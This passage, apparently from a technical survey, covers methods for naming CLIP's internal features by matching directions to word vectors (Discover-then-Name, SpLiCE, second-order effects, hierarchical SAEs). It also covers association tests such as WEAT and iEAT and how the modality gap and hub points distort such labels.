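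Moayeri and colleagues checked the map by classifying translated vectors of ImageNet test images, with good results. This check can't detect the error in the example, because boats predict water in the test images too. The map can also make the opposite error and miss something the model has learned. If CLIP ignores that information, g(x) doesn't depend on it, so the map can discard it and still fit g(x) equally well.

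### The Discover-then-Name rule

No translation is necessary for features of CLIP's own output. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on the pooled vector that CLIP compares with text. Each decoder direction dₖ therefore lies in the shared space, and the naming rule is

label of feature k = the word v with the largest cos(dₖ, T(v))

where T(v) is CLIP's text vector for v. If feature k is the only active feature, the SAE's reconstruction is just a multiple of dₖ. The rule thus picks the word that CLIP would match to an image containing this one concept and nothing else, assuming that the SAE has separated the concepts properly.

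The main SAE had 8,192 features, and the vocabulary was the 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect uses. The published examples include "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The images that activate these features most fit the names well, even in datasets not used to train the SAE. However, Rao and colleagues chose the examples from features with high cosine similarity to their names.

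In a small user study, 22 people rated 15 SAE features, drawn in equal numbers from those with high, intermediate and low cosines, and nine ordinary neurons from CLIP's output, named by CLIP-Dissect. The SAE features generally scored higher, both for having a recognisable common theme and for having an accurate name. This doesn't show that the cosine rule names features better than CLIP-Dissect, because the two groups differed in the kind of unit as well as in the naming method. The study is more useful for showing that themes became less recognisable as the cosine fell. The rule always returns a word, even when there is nothing to name. One example in the survey's instructions pairs the word "specified" with images that have no clear common theme.

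Rao and colleagues also compared the names with human annotations of 102 scene attributes. They scored each image by the intersection over union of its predicted and annotated attributes. The named features averaged 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from comparing the image vector directly with the attribute words, without an SAE.

The best evidence for the names comes from a classifier of land birds and water birds. In its training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The classifier used five SAE features per class, with names such as "sparrow", "gull", "forest" and "beach". When Rao and colleagues kept only the features with bird names, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. If the names had been wrong, choosing features by name should not have helped. However, the test covers only ten features,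 which were among the most useful for the task.

Labels can be misleading when the vocabulary lacks the right word. Two CLIP features had the label "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding these two phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the correct label. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridges", the labels became "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively. Someone who saw only these labels might conclude that CLIP has a feature for detecting Prague.

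### Writing a vector as a sum of words

A feature's direction may combine several concepts, so labelling it with the single nearest word can mislead. Suppose the directions for "water" and "boat" are at right angles, and a feature's direction is 0.8 water plus 0.6 boat. "Water" is the nearer word, with a cosine of 0.8 to the feature. If the vocabulary also includes "harbour", halfway between the two, its cosine to the feature is 0.99 and it becomes the label, even if the feature has nothing to do with harbours.

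SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, uses several words at once. It was designed for whole images. Let z be an image's CLIP vector and C a matrix with one column for each word in the vocabulary. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …), with every weight at least 0

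The penalty usually leaves 5 to 20 words with a weight above zero. The objective resembles that of an SAE, except that the directions are word vectors, so they already have names. Before solving for the weights, SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector to reduce the modality gap.

The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after some filtering for near-duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative weights because a negative concept seldom means anything. "Tiger", for example, has no negative, though "night" might pass for the negative of "day". Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly more accurate but the words less similar to human captions.

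The sum only makes sense if CLIP combines concepts roughly by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one canvas and fitting the combined picture's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. The best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, but the cosine between the weighted sum and the true vector was only 0.76. Addition therefore approximates the combined vector fairly well but misses a substantial part of it.

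SpLiCE's results show a similar gap. Zero-shot classification works nearly as well with the reconstructed vectors as with the originals, yet by cosine similarity the reconstructions are often no closer to the originals than ones built from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning and miss other information in the vector, which they describe as noise. Some of the missing information could also be visual detail with no one- or two-word name. Adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary, for example, considerably improved accuracy on ImageNet.

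A decomposition can be informative even when it lacks the exact name. The decomposition for curly-coated retrievers was "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The one for monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in ImageNet's validation set contain purple flowers.

### Following a neuron's effect to the output

One can decompose any vector in the shared space this way, including the effect of a single neuron. For neurons inside CLIP, the difficulty is finding what they contribute to the final vector.

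*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) considers three ways to measure a neuron's effect. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running state of a patch or the class token. The first method projects this vector directly into the shared space. In CLIP's vision transformers, however, these direct contributions are almost the same for every image, so they can't explain how the neurons distinguish between images. The second method replaces the neuron's activation with its average and measures the total change in the output, but later layers may compensate for the change.

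They chose the third route, through the attention heads of the later layers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between patches and the class token. A neuron's second-order effect on an image is

sum over later heads and patches of (activation × attention weight) × (P V w)

The vector w is the fixed vector that the neuron adds, V is the matrix that a head applies to what it moves, and P is the projection into the shared space. The image affects the first bracket but not PVw, so each head contributes a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the image.

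Approximating each neuron's second-order effect with a single direction r left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, although the contributions of different heads could have pointed in different directions. Each neuron's effect matters for less than 2% of images. Together, the effects are large enough that replacing only them with their averages in layer 9 of a 12-layer model reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing all neuron activations in that layer with their averages changes more but reduced accuracy only to 52.3%, which Gandelsman and colleagues attribute to compensation by later layers.

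The last step is to write r as a weighted sum of text vectors. One neuron's first four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images showed both cars and boats. A nearest-word rule would have found only one of these meanings. But four words leave out much of the direction. It took 128 words or descriptions per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, which most people would consider too many for a label.

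Gandelsman and colleagues also used the words to fool CLIP. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, they found words that the most relevant neurons associate with deer, then generated pictures of dogs alongside the objects those words name. On average, 22.7% of the pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 3.3% when the words were chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. Success rates for four other pairs of classes were between 5.3% and 8.0%. This is good evidence that the words capture something about CLIP's behaviour, but each attack drew on 100 neurons, so we can conclude little from it about the accuracy of any one neuron's description.

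Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar idea to versions of CLIP built from a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. They split each neuron's contribution by attention head. Each neuron-head pair has only one direction, PVw, so replacing the pair's contributions with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when they used one direction for each whole neuron.

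The pairs can be more specific than their neurons. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, and one of its pairs responded to clothing with butterflies on it. The words used to label the pairs are less convincing. That pair's three largest weights were +2.64 for "butterfly", −1.17 for "roses" and +0.91 for "grizzlies", none of which refers to clothing. Another pair, whose top images mostly showed people, had a positive weight for "cnn" and negative weights for "cto" and "varsity". Bu and Gandelsman allow negative weights, and these labels illustrate why SpLiCE forbids them. The pairs are also still polysemantic, though less so than whole neurons.

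### How many features get a trustworthy name

Most of the examples so far are among the better ones. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applied the Discover-then-Name rule to whole SAEs and counted the names that passed a set of checks.

Some SAEs keep the same number of active features for every image, even though some images are more complex than others. The hierarchical SAE, or Matryoshka SAE, addresses this weakness. During training, it reconstructs each vector several times, first from only the few most active features and then from progressively more, and adds up the errors. The features it uses first tend to be broad concepts, and later ones add detail.

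A feature was named with its best word only if that word's cosine with the feature's direction exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice the second-best word's cosine. The table gives the number of features named this way for SAEs of three sizes trained on CLIP's output.

| SAE | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations (strongest of three) | 97 | 31 | 16 |
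| Exactly 64 active features | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| Hierarchical (best version) | 140 | 132 | 121 |

The largest hierarchical SAE has four times as many features as the smallest but no more validated names, so the share of features with a validated name falls from 2.3% to 0.5%.

These figures probably understate how many features have a suitable word. The vocabulary of common caption words included "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a perfect detector of blue would be about equally close to all three and fail the second condition. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek warn against firm conclusions for this reason.

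The cutoff of 0.42 also depends on whether the SAE's learned offset is subtracted from the word vectors. The SAE subtracts this offset from each CLIP vector before encoding it, and the original plan was to do the same to the word vectors. The best cosines were then only about 0.15 to 0.2, so almost every feature would have fallen below the cutoff. Without the subtraction, the best cosines rose above 0.42, yet more than 95% of the words kept the same best-matching feature. The cosines are therefore more useful for ranking matches than for judging whether a match is good.

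Passing the checks doesn't prove that a name is right either, because all three conditions concern vectors and none measures what activates the feature. The researchers did inspect top words by hand. For one feature, named "smile", they also did a check closer to what an engineer needs, showing that the images and captions that activate it most contain smiles.

### Why projecting features onto labels sometimes fails completely

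Hugo Fry (2024) had a worse result in *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*. Fry trained an SAE on the residual stream of a CLIP vision transformer (the running state that passes from layer to layer) and found many features whose top images shared a clear theme. To name them, Fry projected each feature's encoder direction into the shared space and compared it with the text "A photo of a …" for every ImageNet class. Fry wrote in a discussion under the post that this "did not work at all". Decoder directions didn't give good labels either, even when shifted by the decoder's offset. Fry had spent less than a day on this and planned to return to it, so it is an early observation with no measured success rate.

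This attempt differs from Discover-then-Name in several ways, including the choice of direction. A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ, and only the decoder direction is meant to resemble the concept's vector. This distinction might explain Fry's first failure, but not the failure with decoder directions.

The layer is a more likely cause. Rao and colleagues, and Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, trained their SAEs on CLIP's final output, where directions can be compared directly with text. Fry's features came from inside the network, and the projection skipped the layers between them and the output. Gandelsman and colleagues found the same kind of direct projection uninformative for neurons. Their result may not hold for SAE features, but it suggests that a direction from an earlier layer should pass through the later attention heads before being compared with words.

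The geometry of the shared space probably also contributes. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that SAEs trained on such spaces mostly learn concepts that belong to either images or text, not both. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can turn well-aligned image and text vectors into poorly aligned features. A feature that describes only images may have no word close to its direction. But this problem also affects SAEs on CLIP's output, where the rule works for some features. It can therefore explain why few features get good names, but not why Fry found none.

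Fry's vocabulary also made naming harder, because ImageNet has 118 dog breeds but no class called "dog", and Fry's dog features mixed many breeds. A working method should still have given those features a list of breeds. The result may also be partly due to chance. If 2.3% of features have a clear name, a person who looks at 20 random features has a 63% chance of seeing none with a clear name.

On this evidence, the layer best explains the complete failure, and the geometry best explains the low success rate elsewhere. Training the same kind of SAE on both layers and naming the features with the same vocabulary would test this, but neither Fry nor Rao and colleagues did so.

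### Training CLIP so that its features respond to words

If SAEs separate images from text, one remedy is to build the sparse features into CLIP itself. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trains CLIP with final vectors of 55,296 numbers instead of 768 and replaces negative values with zero. Each number is then a feature, and the training objective stays the same. On average, less than 1% of the features are active for an image. One version scored 77.0% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data.

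Most of the features respond to both images and text, so naming them is simple. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The vocabulary combines the 20,000 common words with one word from each synonym group in WordNet, a large dictionary of word meanings. This method is activation matching with words in place of images, and it doesn't need a decoder direction.

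The size of the vocabulary doesn't show how many features have been named. Qin and colleagues report that words and images match for most features, but they don't count how many names are correct. Some of their examples are only partly right. One feature responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips. Sparse CLIP is also a new model, so its labels don't describe the features of CLIP models already in use.

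### Compared with matching activations

| | Matching activations | Matching directions |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Probing images and a way to describe them | A vector in the shared space, or a way to translate it |
| Main cost | Running all the images through the network | Encoding the vocabulary once, plus any translation |
| Can be applied to | Any unit in any vision model | CLIP's output, and other layers or models after translation |
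| Typical error | Naming something that often appears alongside the concept | Naming a nearby word that doesn't describe what activates the feature |

Matching directions takes very little computation once the vectors exist. The SAE in Discover-then-Name requires 8,192 × 20,000, or about 164 million, cosines, which a graphics processor can compute in seconds. Translation adds more computation. Text-to-Concept requires a pass over a large image collection, and the second-order effects method requires images to find each neuron's main direction.

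Naming a feature by its direction depends less on the probing set. Even if a bird is too rare in the probing set for matching activations to give a reliable label, the feature's direction can still lie close to the embedding of the bird's name. But two SAE features with identical decoder directions and different encoder rows would get the same name, even if one fired on boats and the other on water. Matching activations would tell them apart if the probing set contained boats on land and water without boats.

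CLIP-Dissect and Discover-then-Name should disagree about the boat classifier's feature, which fires on water but lies nearest to "boat". A disagreement like this is a good reason to examine a feature more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence for a label than it would be if the methods were independent, because both rely on CLIP's text encoder and can choose the same wrong word if CLIP confuses two concepts.

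## Measuring associations between groups of images and words

A nearest-word label depends on the cosine between one feature and one word. Researchers who study stereotypes average the same kind of cosine over groups to test, for example, whether men's names are closer to career words than women's names are in an embedding space. An engineer could use the same test to check whether pictures of boats are closer to words for water than pictures of cars are in CLIP.

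### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It imitates the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words or pictures into paired categories and tend to respond faster when they associate the categories in a pair. The WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of response times.

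The test needs two target sets of equal size, X and Y, and two attribute sets, A and B. Each target w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic compares the two target sets:

S = (sum of s(x) over X) − (sum of s(y) over Y)

The effect size measures how cleanly the scores separate the two sets:

d = (mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

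A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It pools the targets, splits them into two sets of equal size in every possible way and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least as large as its value for the original sets.

Suppose X contains two pictures of boats and Y two pictures of road vehicles, with these invented CLIP similarities:

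| Picture | "sea" | "lake" | "road" | "street" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boat | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ferry | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Van | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

S is 0.24 − (−0.08) = 0.32. The means of the two sets differ by 0.16 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.082, so d is 1.94. The maximum is 2, which requires identical scores within each set. Four pictures can be split into two sets of two in only six ways, and the p-value always includes the actual split, so p is 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest value possible with two pictures per set. Sets of eight allow 12,870 splits, so p can be much lower.

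Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from 840 billion words and symbols of web text. With eight male and eight female names as targets, and career and family words as attributes, d was 1.81 and p was below 0.001. They also scored single words, dividing s(w) by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attributes. The gender scores of 50 occupation names had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation. An association can therefore reflect the world accurately, and the test doesn't distinguish accurate associations from prejudiced ones.

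The results can depend heavily on the chosen words. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the words into neutral sentences such as "This is love" and tested models that turn whole sentences into vectors. For the language model BERT, the association of men with mathematics and women with art had a p-value of 0.00001. With science in place of mathematics, it was 0.14. May and colleagues conclude that a set of sentences that a person would group under one concept may not form a coherent group for the model. They also warn that the test can detect an association but can't show that there is none. (The frequency of the chosen words in the training text also affects the scores.)

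### From words to images

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) kept the formulas and replaced the word vectors with image vectors. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) works on models with no text encoder, because all four sets consist of pictures. For example, they represented the attribute "pleasant" with 55 pictures of things such as sunsets, and "unpleasant" with 55 pictures of things such as morgues.

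Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet without its labels: iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learns by matching altered copies of the same picture. Of 15 associations known from tests on people, eight were significant in at least one model. Both models associated flowers with pleasantness and men with careers. To check for false alarms, they shuffled the flower and insect pictures together with the attribute pictures 1,000 times. About 1.2% of the shuffles produced an association at p < 0.01, close to the 1% expected by chance. False alarms still add up when researchers run many tests. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) used 39 association tests per model, and at a threshold of p < 0.05 about two would be positive by chance.

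Steed and Caliskan attribute the seven missing associations to small samples, since some groups had as few as four pictures. This explanation is plausible for some of the associations, but the effect for race was in the opposite direction to the human result (−0.62 in iGPT and −0.57 in SimCLRv2). A larger sample would have to reverse that estimate, not just make it more precise.

The results also differed between the two models. The association between light skin and pleasantness had an effect size of 1.26 in iGPT and −0.19 in SimCLRv2. For thin people and pleasantness, the effect sizes were 1.67 and −0.30. One possible reason comes from *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023), which reports that many associations in the early layers of vision transformers, including those for skin tone and weight, are connected to simple properties such as pixel brightness.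 iGPT, which is trained to predict pixels, may keep more of this information than SimCLRv2, which is trained to ignore changes of colour. If so, the iGPT result may show only that dark pictures resemble other dark pictures. Steed and Caliskan say that a positive result applies only to the sampled images unless those images represent the intended concept well.

### Pictures and words in the same test

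A shared space like CLIP's allows mixed sets, as in the boat example, where the targets are pictures and the attributes are words. Other models take a word and a picture together and produce a single vector for the pair. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, designed Grounded-WEAT for two such models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, and collected 10,228 images for it.

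The pictures make it possible to vary what the model sees while the words stay the same. Suppose the targets are "man" and "woman" and the attributes are "lawyer" and "teacher". Let Aₓ be the word "lawyer" paired with pictures of male lawyers and Aᵧ the same word with pictures of female lawyers, and define Bₓ and Bᵧ in the same way for teachers. Ross and colleagues ran three tests:

1. **Is there an association whatever the picture shows?** Both targets are compared with all the pictures, using Aₓ and Aᵧ together as one attribute and Bₓ and Bᵧ together as the other.
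2. **Does it persist against visual evidence?** "Man" is compared with Aₓ and Bₓ, and "woman" with Aᵧ and Bᵧ. The pictures show women as lawyers just as clearly as men.
3. **How much do the pictures matter?** The test measures how far each target's score moves when pictures of one gender replace pictures of the other.

On pictures from Google Images, the first test gave effect sizes for gender and occupation of 0.91 in VisualBERT and 1.80 in ViLBERT. The second gave 0.79 and 1.77, so pictures of female lawyers barely weakened the association. Ross and colleagues conclude that the associations come mostly from language. The third test supports this conclusion on the Google pictures, with effect sizes of 0.15 and −0.25. On pictures from ViLBERT's training collection, however, the effect size for ViLBERT was 1.89. The pictures strongly affected the result there, so the conclusion may not hold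 beyond the Google images.

### Pretraining data and association in 131 CLIP models

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures, trained on 26 datasets. It ran 26 tests on each model, for a total of 3,406 effect sizes. Every test measured association with pleasantness for one of five pairs of targets: flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, and young and old people. Some tests used only images or only text, and others paired image targets with text attributes, or the reverse. The attributes were the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from collections that people had rated.

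In the table, a positive effect size means the first group is closer to pleasantness. The last column gives the significant correlations, across models, between the effect size and accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks.

| Targets | Mean effect size | Standard deviation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
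| European Americans, African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 (pictures only) |
| Women, men | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.51 (picture targets, text attributes), −0.27 (text only) |
| Young, old | 0.01 | 0.74 | none |

The average for age hides two opposite results. Young people were closer to pleasantness in text, and old people were closer in pictures.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues fitted a regression to find out what makes some models score higher than others. The predictors were the training dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters. The baseline was CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned images in which a general token replaces people's names. Compared with training on CC12M, training on the DFN datasets raised the effect size by 0.61 on average, and training on most other datasets raised it by 0.31 to 0.40. Neither architecture nor size had a significant effect at p < 0.01.

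DFN uses a neural network to select good image-text pairs from a larger collection called CommonPool. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues suggest that such filtering strengthens associations, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the influence of datasets in general. The estimate for CommonPool is 0.40, and its 95% confidence interval (0.19 to 0.61) overlaps with DFN's (0.38 to 0.84). Nobody trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter for this comparison.

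The study doesn't give the share of variation in effect sizes that the training data explains, but its figures imply that it is at most 16%. The datasets' average effects lie between 0 and 0.61, so their variance is at most (0.61/2)², or 0.09, compared with 0.59 for all 3,406 effect sizes. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between the tests, such as the gap between the flower and race results. The 16% limit would be too low if a dataset strengthened some associations and weakened others, because the regression gives each dataset only one average effect.

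The finding that architecture matters little applies to CLIP models. iGPT and SimCLRv2 were trained on the same photographs but gave different results for skin tone and weight, so how a model is trained can matter too.

### What an association score leaves open

A significant WEAT result shows that one group of vectors lies closer to A, relative to B, than another group does, but not that the model used this difference in any decision.

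If every similarity with "road" and "street" in the boat example were 0.20 higher, every s would be 0.20 lower, so S, p and the effect size d would stay the same. But a classifier that picks the nearest of the four words would then answer "road" for all four pictures, boats and cars alike. The effect size also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If the differences between the pictures' scores were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.94, though the differences might be too small to change any of the classifier's answers.

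Association tests on an encoder's embeddings also can't detect changes in a layer on top of the encoder. If retraining the boat classifier's final layer ended the classifier's dependence on the water feature, an intervention inside the classifier would detect the change, but an association test on the encoder's vectors would give the same result before and after.

A model's behaviour can also be stereotyped when its association scores are low, so low scores can be falsely reassuring. Steed and Caliskan found few significant associations in the features that iGPT uses to predict pixels. They then had iGPT complete cropped portraits of ten artificial faces, eight times each. 52.5% of the completed images of women showed a bikini or low-cut top, while 42.5% of those of men showed a suit or other career clothing. The sample was small, and none of the association tests measured sexualisation directly.

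### Whether correlation with behaviour is enough

An association score may be enough for choosing between models if it predicts their decisions, even if it doesn't explain them. The correlations in the table above don't show that it predicts how models treat different groups, because they only concern accuracy. They suggest that more accurate models separate flowers from insects more clearly, which isn't a fault.

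In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction more directly. In one experiment, they scored 1,000 face pictures from each of six groups by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words. They then retrieved the 500 closest texts for each picture and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words in those texts. Across 114 such analyses on two CLIP models and BLIP-2, the average rank correlation between association scores and retrieval results was 0.83.

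This figure is less impressive than it looks, because retrieval ranks texts by their cosine similarity to the picture, so the association score and the outcome both summarize the same set of similarities. The correlations were also computed within one group at a time, so they could be high without any difference between groups. This would happen, for example, if CLIP put smiling faces closer to pleasant words regardless of who was smiling. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, since it varies between groups. In one BLIP-2 experiment, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. They concede that their design doesn't fully establish causation.

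Still, the result supports a limited use of the scores. A search engine that ranks pictures by their cosine with a query bases its output on these similarities, so the score describes its behaviour fairly directly for similar words and pictures. The score is much weaker evidence of behaviour when further training comes between the embedding and the decision. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues cite earlier work on vision-language models in which association and behaviour did not correlate consistently after such training. They also cite work on language models in which reducing the association before further training did little to prevent discriminatory results.

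Studies of text models have reached similar conclusions. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found positive correlations between WEAT scores and biased behaviour only in very restricted settings, and advises against using WEAT to measure a model's bias. Part of the problem was that the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the behavioural tests. The correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed near zero for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a different association measure, which had correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset. When the association came from another dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

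Engineers can use association scores to decide which models and groups to examine first, but a low score is a poor reason to skip the examination. In the 2024 analysis, word vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

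## How the shape of the embedding space distorts labels

The nearest-word rule and the association tests both treat a high cosine as a sign of shared meaning. In CLIP's space, though, the cosine also depends on whether each vector comes from an image or a text, and on how close the vector is to the centre of its group. A word near the centre can have a high cosine with many unrelated features.

### The modality gap

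If CLIP's image vectors pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero. Instead, they all point roughly the same way and form a narrow cone, and the text vectors form another. Let p be the average image vector and q the average text vector. The gap vector is the difference between them:

g = p − q

*TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) measures g in 18 CLIP models, with all image and text vectors scaled to length 1, and finds that its length is between 0.70 and 0.85. In a typical model, an image has practically no captions among its ten nearest neighbours, even when the pool contains its own caption. The reported distances imply a cosine of only about 0.31 between a matching image and caption.

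Most of this separation lies along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined five encoders from CLIP and the similar SigLIP family. One direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared length of g, and a vector's position along it distinguished images from texts without error.

The best known of several explanations for the gap comes from a 2022 paper by Liang and colleagues, according to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026). A network with random weights already maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and CLIP's two encoders start with different weights, so they start with different cones. Training need not bring the cones together, because adding the same amount to every similarity in a batch doesn't change CLIP's objective.

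Other explanations concern the data. Some web captions don't match their images, and even a good caption leaves out most of what its image shows. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

Dhimoïla and colleagues studied the gap by training SAEs on six models, with a small penalty that pushes each feature's activity to be similar for an image and its caption. The features that responded to both images and text accounted for all of the alignment between them. Features that responded to only one accounted for the gap, and a few very active ones behaved like constant offsets. Removing the features that responded to only one closed the gap without harming performance.

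*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap is useful because some information belongs to only one modality, such as texture in images and tone in text. The evidence is thin, since deleting the 554 numbers in CLIP's output that texts activate most lowered accuracy on a text task by 3.0 points, while deleting 554 chosen at random lowered it by 2.0.

### Hubs

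A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measures this with a point's k-occurrence, the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average k-occurrence is always k, but hubs have far higher values and antihubs have a value of zero.

Salvy and colleagues calculated 5-occurrences for four image encoders on four image collections. Without hubs, the values in the middle column of the table below would be slightly above 2, and those in the last column would be under 1%.

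| Encoder | 5-occurrence of the top 1% of images, relative to the average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.8 to 16.6 times | 20% to 31% |
| InceptionV3 | 5.7 to 12.9 times | 20% to 28% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 to 6.5 times | 10% to 14% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 to 10.1 times | 20% to 26% |

Hubs are common in high-dimensional spaces. Two random vectors x and y with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the squared distance between them is about ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A point slightly closer to the centre is therefore slightly closer to every other point. Cosine similarity removes this advantage because it ignores length, and there would be no hubs if the points were spread evenly over a sphere. But real embeddings are spread unevenly, and points in dense regions become the nearest neighbours of points in sparser ones. Scaling every vector to length 1 reduced the figure for the top 1% only from 8.8 to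 6.0, averaged over 17 combinations of encoder and dataset.

The cones in CLIP's space bias labels towards some words. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine between a word vector t and the image vectors is exactly t · p, where p is the mean image vector. A word that points towards p is therefore closer than other words to images in general.

Hubs cause many errors when people use CLIP to search for images. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each image appeared among the top 15 results for a set of captions. Most images appeared rarely, but a few appeared extremely often, and these were mostly irrelevant to the captions. Alomari and colleagues measured the errors directly on COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. They called an image a hub if its 10-occurrence was in the top 5%. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, 41% of the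 wrong first results for a caption were hubs. The median across 21 CLIP models was 28.1%, or 42.8% when images were the queries and captions were the results.

Hubs will always take up more than 5% of the places, because they are defined by how often the model retrieves them. But the excess is much larger than chance would produce. If the model retrieved at random from 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, the top 5% of images would fill about 7% of the places, and the top 5% of captions about 14%.

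Naming a feature is also a nearest-neighbour search, with the feature as the query and the words as candidates. A word's 1-occurrence is then the number of features it labels. With 8,192 features and 20,000 words, at least 11,808 words will have a 1-occurrence of zero. A word that labels hundreds of features is therefore more suspicious than one that labels none.

### How a shared component misnames a feature

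Suppose that all the features of a model partly point in the same direction m, which has length 1. A feature that responds to water has the direction

d = 0.8m + s

where s is at right angles to m and represents water. The table gives invented dot products for two word vectors of length 1. If s has length 0.6, then d also has length 1 and its dot products with the words are cosines.

| Word | With m | With s | With d | With d after removing m |
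|---|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.2 |
| "water" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.4 |

The nearest word to the feature is "photo", although "water" fits the specific part of the feature twice as well. Removing m from the feature moves "water" ahead of "photo".

It is tempting to correct the words instead, by subtracting the average word vector q from each one. For a fixed feature, this changes no ranking by dot product:

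d · (t − q) = d · t − d · q

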